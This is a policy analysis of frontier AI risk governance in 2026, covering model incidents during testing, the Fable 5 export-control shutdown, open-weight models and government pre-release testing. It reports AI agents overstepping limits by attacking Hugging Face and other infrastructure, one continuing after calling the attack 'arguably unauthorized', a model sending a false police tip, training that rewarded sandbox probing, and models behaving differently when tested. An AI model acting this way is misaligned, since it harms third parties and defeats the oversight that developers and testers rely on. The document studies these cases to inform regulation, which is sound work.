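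OpenAI now trains models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as it described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools. This wider monitoring probably matters more than how quickly staff can halt output, since in July the agents had days to act because nobody at OpenAI knew what they were doing.

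### Faulty test systems or models that work around limits

LeCun attributes the Hugging Face attack to a leaky sandbox. That explanation fits the Anthropic and Meta cases well, where someone had left a connection on that ordinary security engineering can find and close. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is similarly cautious about OpenAI's case. In it, Dubach separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed, and argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI".

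The companies' own findings partly support this view. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. Its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. The known damage was also small and mostly repairable. Companies can change passwords and rebuild servers, but they can't be sure of retrieving copied data.

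The low rate of six intrusions in 141,006 runs is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it can reach the internet, because many of those runs may never have had a working connection. In the British test, where the model had internet access, the share was 9 in 43, or about 21%. That figure comes from one model on one difficult task, so it isn't a general rate either.

Faulty engineering doesn't explain everything the models did. LeCun thought OpenAI's agents had followed their instructions, but OpenAI says the agents' actions went against the goals of their tasks. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, while some others refused to take part. Training had apparently made matters worse, because one training run rewarded attempts to find hidden files and test the system's limits, and these attempts became more common during the run.

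Anthropic also came to judge its own cases more harshly. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later altered the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the target was real, and the model still attacked. By September Anthropic was calling the models' actions misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developer wanted. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack. The police tip and the other October cases were much milder, but they show that models can work around limits even when their task isn't hacking.

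A more capable model with this tendency can get further before anyone stops it, so the effects may grow with capability unless developers reduce the tendency faster than the models' abilities increase. The evidence is mixed. The newest of the three models in the table was the only one that stopped, which Anthropic found encouraging, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. At OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack was more capable than the public model that took part.

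Developers need secure test systems on either view, but the views differ on how long a repair will last. If the problem is careless configuration, a thorough inspection should fix it for some time. If models keep finding new ways to escape, a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, and someone has to test it again for each new model.

### Rules for testing and internal use

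A check at public launch would have come too late for many of these incidents, because the harm occurred while developers were still testing the models. It might never have applied to the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI did not intend to release it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been public for about nine months when it sent the false police tip. A launch check could have come in time, but it would not have governed how Anthropic itself used the model afterwards.

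Most of the tests were pre-release checks for dangerous abilities, so a law that required more of these checks without setting conditions for how testers run them could cause more incidents. The experience of Irregular and the AI Security Institute shows that handing the work to an outside firm or a government doesn't remove the danger.

Testing before release also misses some problems that internal use reveals. OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It paused access and built new tests from what it learned. Limited internal use can therefore be a valuable trial if the developer contains the model and monitors it.

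Liability gives developers too little reason to take this care. In Shavell's model, a company takes too little care if its victims may never sue, and the companies that Anthropic reached did not know about the attacks. A developer that searches its records may also create evidence against itself. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents anyway, but a less scrupulous company could choose not to search.

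OpenAI itself now supports some rules for this stage. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as they are in those industries.

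Outside assessors could check such documents. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November, in which METR and three other organisations evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. But the pilot is voluntary, so OpenAI can end it, and it does not bind OpenAI's competitors.

The proposals differ greatly in how much they would burden developers. Rules could require a company to isolate its tests, monitor its agents, keep records and report any intrusion. These duties would fall mainly on a few large developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of this. Requiring permission for each training run, as in Salvador's scheme, would burden developers far more. A regulator would have to judge a model that does not yet exist, and the requirement would restrict the research that LeCun most wanted to leave free. The incidents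 of 2026 are strong evidence for the lighter duties, but the damage was too small for these incidents alone to justify requiring a licence to train.

A reporting duty would also need to come with monitoring. The 24-hour deadline in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act starts only when a manufacturer learns of the problem. Under a similar rule for AI tests, Anthropic could have reported its January intrusion in August and still met the deadline.

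## Whether a released model can be withdrawn

Checks before release matter less if a developer can quickly withdraw a dangerous model. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off a far more capable model, Claude Fable 5, the same day the American government ordered it to restrict access. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model like this, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

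### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests about hacking, so that a small breach of the filters would expose only harmless abilities.

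Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filters. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

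On 26 June Lutnick let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had by then agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

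Withdrawing Fable 5 was easy because it is a closed model. Anthropic could not undo whatever people had done with the model in its first three days, but it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could at least look for misuse afterwards. On 12 June it said it knew of no bypass that had led to harm.

### Why a rule about foreigners ended access for everyone

If an engineer in Ohio gives controlled technology to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, American export law may treat this as an export to Canada, even if the technology never leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Lutnick applied the idea to a language model, so a foreign student in Chicago who typed a question to Fable 5 would count as receiving an export.

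To obey the order and keep its American users, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the person behind each request, and it had no reliable way to check. Many requests reach the model through other companies' software, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes, so Anthropic may never deal directly with the person making them. The order took effect immediately, and Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

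Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends private letters about semiconductor exports to China, but only about particular buyers. The Anthropic directive covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

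The law probably does not stretch that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters or code, so the developer has hardly "released" the model to that user. The department itself said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

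The government could reply that a company can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation may not be enough to make access to a model a deemed export. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order a week before Lutnick lifted it, and Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled in late July.

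### Whether the order was justified

Much depends on what Amazon's technique got out of Fable 5, which the two sides dispute. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the technique opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says that Fable 5 only identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

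Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. These included the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. If these results are right, the marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker shut out of Fable 5 could have got the same help from other models.

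Anthropic had an interest in that result, but over 100 security leaders agreed that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely dangerous. The free-market R Street Institute objected that the government had imposed no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the government's own testers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to stay unavailable for more than two weeks.

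The government's case is stronger in light of what officials knew on that Friday. A bypass found within three days of launch might have been the first of many, and only the filters kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. In that position, it can be sensible to restrict a model first and investigate afterwards. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Even if the government's account is right, uncertainty justifies a pause of a few days much better than one of 18 days.

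The order also didn't fit the danger very well. An American criminal could misuse a hacking tool as easily as a foreign criminal could. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American could have kept using a model the government considered unsafe, while security staff in Canada and Britain could not have.

Politics may have played a part in the June order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The blacklisting doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but outsiders have no good way to rule that out because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

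### Whether a review before launch would have been cheaper

There seems to be no public estimate of the shutdown's total cost. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Legion, which employs developers in Canada, claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is probably exaggerated, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. Security teams also lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. An open letter that Steptoe quotes complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

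Some problems remained after Fable 5 returned. The new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days. Rasser worries more about foreign customers, who now know that the US government can cut them off without warning and may therefore prefer Chinese models.

Rasser proposes a compulsory 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings. He thinks it would cost less than shutdowns because it would mostly overlap with tests developers already run, and companies can plan for a scheduled delay. A certificate might also help them win foreign customers.

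His conclusion depends on how often shutdowns would happen without a review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review delays every release by 10 days. Without it, the government shuts down one model in ten for 18 days, and each day of shutdown does three times as much harm as a day of delay because customers have started to rely on the model. The expected harm from shutdowns is then 0.1 × 18 × 3, equivalent to 5.4 days of delay per model, which is less than the 10 days the review adds. If the review overlaps with existing tests enough to add only three days, it does less harm than the shutdowns.

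That calculation also assumes the review prevents every shutdown, and Fable 5's history gives some reason to doubt it. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, but Amazon still found its bypass. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had approved the release. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so a longer review would probably have found some bypasses and missed others.

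A settled process could still have helped by establishing beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Rasser would match the response to the severity, with a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass and limits on access for more serious ones. For an acute threat, the government could order temporary measures after a 72-hour review. That might have been enough time to run the same tests on GPT-5.5 and find that it could do what Fable 5 had done.

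The Atlantic Council article recommends that the government produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a model, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened this shutdown, which ended sooner, but a written finding might have, because Anthropic could have challenged it. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, likewise wants Congress to settle who may order a shutdown and when. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Clear rules for emergencies would be useful with or without compulsory review before release, since some dangers will appear only after launch.

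### Why nobody can recall open weights

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model's files, the developer can't monitor or block that person's use of them. Removing the files from the official site stops new downloads there, but people who already have copies can still use and share them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that releasing an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

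Users can also remove a released model's safeguards. Filters and account checks are separate programs on the developer's servers, so people who run the model themselves can do without them. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can often train it away fairly easily. Some models rarely refuse even without such training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it.

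The size of the largest models gives governments some control for a while. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would therefore use such a model through a hosting company, and a government could order a company in its jurisdiction to stop offering it. A well-funded attacker could still buy or rent the necessary machines. Models small enough for consumer hardware also match the performance of the most advanced models within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

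### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), and AISI have estimated this lag for hacking ability alone.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
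| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It also changes with every release. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, Willison noted that it scored 55 on an index of general ability. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Newer closed models have since overtaken it.

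These figures may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The lag may be shorter on public questions because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. The estimates also leave out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released.

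### What the lag means for holding back a closed model

The lag limits how much harm a developer can prevent by withholding a closed model. Suppose a model would let attackers do an extra $1 billion of damage a month until defenders finish their repairs, which takes a year. Withholding it for that year would prevent $12 billion if nobody else could build such a model, but only $6 billion if an equally capable open-weight model appeared after six months. In the earlier rule for judging a check, this would halve *L*, the harm that only early action avoids.

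If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would appear in October or November. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Mythos Preview had most clearly outperformed its predecessor at writing exploits for known Firefox flaws.

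The two tests differed, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI also cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat that unusually large jump. But the cheap attack on a major browser used a model that anyone can download, which suggests defenders had only months to prepare.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such abilities from attackers, and he agreed. His argument, like Kapoor and Narayanan's objection, is stronger against permanent restrictions than against a short delay. Holding back a closed model may also lengthen defenders' head start, because rivals can't distil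 it without access to its outputs, though it is hard to say by how much.

### The dispute over checks on open weights

The main argument for stricter checks on open-weight models is that developers cannot withdraw or control them after publication. Any test would therefore have to come before publication and measure what the model can do without its safeguards. Some critics object to open weights on broader grounds. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, warned of "a dystopian hellscape" if open-weight models came to dominate. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models that compete with open ones.

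The most serious practical objection is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American law could stop Amazon from publishing Ergo, but not Moonshot from publishing Kimi. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already more capable than Ergo, so banning Ergo would barely slow an attacker who wanted the best model available. It would mainly push American companies that want open weights towards Chinese models. Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Restrictions would work much better if China adopted them too. It has its own reasons to do so, since a computer worm or an epidemic started with Kimi could easily reach China.

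Open weights also have considerable benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and can rely on the model staying the same. Some kinds of safety research require access to the parameters. Open-weight models are often much cheaper, too. AISI put the cost of one long hacking test at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was weaker on that test.

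The Fable 5 shutdown provided another argument for openness. If Legion had run an open-weight model on its own servers, neither the developer nor the Commerce Department could have switched it off remotely. Honest users of open-weight models are protected from an arbitrary recall for the same reason that a dangerous model cannot be recalled once its weights are released.

However, checks on frontier models would leave many popular examples of openness unaffected. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. A rule based on dangerous abilities would not need to cover either.

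Such a rule could also exempt models like Ergo that are not clearly more capable than those anyone can already download, because they add little risk. Moonshot offered both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro through its servers before it published their weights, which left time for testing. In July, AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer prevent their release. Testers could do much of that work on the hosted version, while Moonshot could still change its plans. Even if Moonshot ignored the results, defenders would learn a few weeks earlier what capabilities attackers were about to gain.

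## Voluntary government testing in the United States and Britain

Government scientists in Britain and the United States test some frontier models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rely on developers to volunteer their models, because neither country has a national law requiring developers to submit unreleased models. In 2026 the American government made this arrangement more formal but kept the details secret. In Britain, a committee of MPs asked for legal powers, and the business secretary rejected compulsory testing.

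### How a government test works

The developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and gives the testers an account. The account may give access to a version without the usual filters and refusals, so the testers can see what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. The testers set the model tasks that a computer can mark, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and repeat each task because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. Experts also question the model by hand and try to defeat its filters. The testers then report to the developer, which decides whether to change the model, add safeguards or release it as planned.

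How much testers can find depends on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. These probabilities can reveal that a model that refused a dangerous question 20 times came close to answering it. With white-box access, the tester can examine all the parameters and train the model further, for example to remove its refusals.

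Testers also need information, such as what the model was trained on and what the developer's own tests found, so they know where to look for gaps. Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels.

| Level | What the developer provides | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
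| 2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| 3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A very large jump in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Outside testers often get only black-box access and only a few days to use it. AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Developers have some good reasons to limit access. A tester could leak trade secrets or a way past the filters, and a dishonest one could use an unfiltered model to plan an attack. Helping testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts that record what each tester did.

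### What the testers have found

AISI's most detailed published results are on hacking. After Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in April 2026, AISI built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than the earlier network, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The builders also reviewed its security design, as a careful company would, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

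OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on this network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

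Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that the model can reliably beat this network, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that. The successes are weaker evidence about real companies, because no security staff were watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get it to do. But the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models is too large to be due to chance, and it appeared within months.

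CAISI's findings are much harder to judge. Before 2026, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. CAISI's favourable judgement of Claude Fable 5's safeguards is public only because Anthropic reported it.

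There seems to be no public case of a government test stopping or delaying a launch. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale, and did not report that the results had changed OpenAI's plans. The closest case is Fable 5, which returned after CAISI had tested its new filter, but Amazon's researchers, not government testers, had found the original problem.

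This record doesn't show that the tests are useless. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside tests can help companies improve their safeguards, and a developer that fixes a fault before launch may never mention it. The Zero Energy result also gives defenders a better idea of what attackers will soon be able to do. But a government that wants to make testing compulsory cannot yet point to a disaster that a voluntary test prevented.

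### Why a test can miss a dangerous ability

Suppose a model can carry out a serious attack, but succeeds in only 5% of attempts. Testers who have time for 10 attempts have a 40% chance of seeing at least one success. With 60 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. An attacker who later makes 1,000 attempts at $50 each would spend $50,000 and could expect about 50 successes. Short testing periods therefore favour attackers, who have no deadline.

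In the earlier example of irreversible harm, raising the detection rate from 40% to 95% would prevent another $550 million of expected harm, which could justify several weeks of delay. Extra time is worth less if testers repeat the same attempts without learning from them. Charnock and colleagues stress that longer access lets testers design new tests for the specific model and fix faulty ones.

A model may also do badly because the testers did not find the instructions, tools or additional training that would reveal an ability. A quick series of questions can miss it. After release, thousands of users will look for better instructions and tools or train the model further, and some will be more patient than the testers. Testers can read the model's reasoning to help them tell whether it refused a task, misunderstood it or couldn't do it.

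Even a thorough test covers only one version of a model. A newer version of Mythos Preview took over the simpler network twice as often as the version AISI had tested about a month earlier. Outsiders can also improve a model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their persuasion experiments. To keep up, testers would have to examine important updates as well as launches, which they may not manage with a week for each model.

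A government test suite that covered only weapons and hacking would have missed other dangers, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence than it appears.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. The head start in Zero Energy may have made GPT-6.2 Astra look somewhat more capable than it is, and a network without defenders is easier to attack than one with them. With more time, testers could also correct these errors in the setup and run the test again. For now, a government test is better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it doesn't.

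### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, tells officials to develop a classified set of tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted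 partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the public may get it much later. For example, a developer might give the government a model on 1 March and share it with banks and software companies on 31 March. If the developer then waited two months for these partners to repair their systems, the public launch would be at the end of May. The order does not require this second wait, but Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview.

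Thirty days would be much better than the week or less that AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the order sets a maximum and no minimum, so a developer could offer three days. It also defines covered models only by their hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone make a biological virus or encouraged delusions. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers might decline to take part, and that storing sensitive details about models on federal computers could make those computers a target.

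The order's plans for defence may matter more than its plans for testing. It requires the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse that would confirm software vulnerabilities, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches. Officials must also help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These measures address a weakness in the response to Mythos Preview, where slow repairs limited the benefit of holding back the model. But the order depends on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027.

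The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale likewise concludes, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers keep control of the date.

### American testers before British ones

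The order left the details to a framework that officials would work out with developers. They finalised it in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet published it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had been able to read it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

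In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Stan was relaying a report by Politico, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. An American official said the United States wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

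Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access. The request did not end AISI's work, as AISI published tests of two OpenAI models in December.

A short head start is reasonable because, if a model can find flaws in widely used software, every additional group with access makes a leak slightly more likely. But Britain is a close ally with one of the most experienced testing teams. It also uses much of the same software and can't prepare for a danger it doesn't know about.

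If American and British teams test a model one after the other, the second team is more likely to have too little time. Suppose the American team finds half of a model's serious faults and the British team would find half of the rest, for a total of 75%. If the British team gets the model only after launch, its findings come too late for any fault that does irreversible harm. The two teams could test at the same time and share their findings, which would probably catch more faults without a longer delay.

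### Whether the review is a licence in practice

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order rules out a formal one. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary but with "mandatory implications". Whether it is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to join the voluntary review. If a company believes that skipping the review makes a shutdown more likely, it may treat the review as compulsory. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

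The government is also a large customer. WilmerHale thinks the voluntary terms may well become part of procurement standards, security guidance and contracts. A developer that refused the review could then lose government work, and perhaps the business of banks and utilities that have to follow the guidance. Officials also help choose which companies get early access, so a developer that wants to sell a covered model to a particular partner has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

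The label still goes too far in one respect, because it is illegal to release a drug without approval but legal to release a model without this review. A developer with little government business could ignore the framework, and a foreign developer of open-weight models has even less reason to join. The system therefore puts the most pressure on the large American companies that already cooperate.

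If the review does work like a licence, secrecy makes it a poor one. The FDA publishes what a drug company must show, and the company can challenge a refusal in court. A developer facing an informal request has no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal. The public can't tell whether officials held back a model because of a test result, a diplomatic dispute or a grudge. Kapoor and Narayanan thought voluntary evaluation needed relatively little justification, but that judgement is harder to defend when a company cannot safely refuse. Publishing the framework while keeping the technical benchmarks secret would solve much of this problem with little risk to security.

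### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord with the White House, the Joint Commitment. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

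| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum company standards for those controls into effect, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

An outside auditor could fill gaps left by a short government test by following a model through training and internal use, where the incidents of July 2026 happened, and returning after each major update. OpenAI may already be close to meeting this promise through the embedded assessments it began in November.

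However, the accord is much weaker than a legal duty to undergo an audit. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release several models before the first audit ended. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending its client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to common accounting standards and can lose their licences. Safety auditors would need similar standards before an outsider could compare one company's audit with another's.

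### Hassabis's proposal for a testing body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in July. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, describes an American-led standards body that would test frontier models for national security threats before release. It would look for dangerous abilities and hacking risks, and check whether users can get past a model's safeguards. The body would cover American and foreign models, open and closed. Hassabis hopes it could become the basis for international standards.

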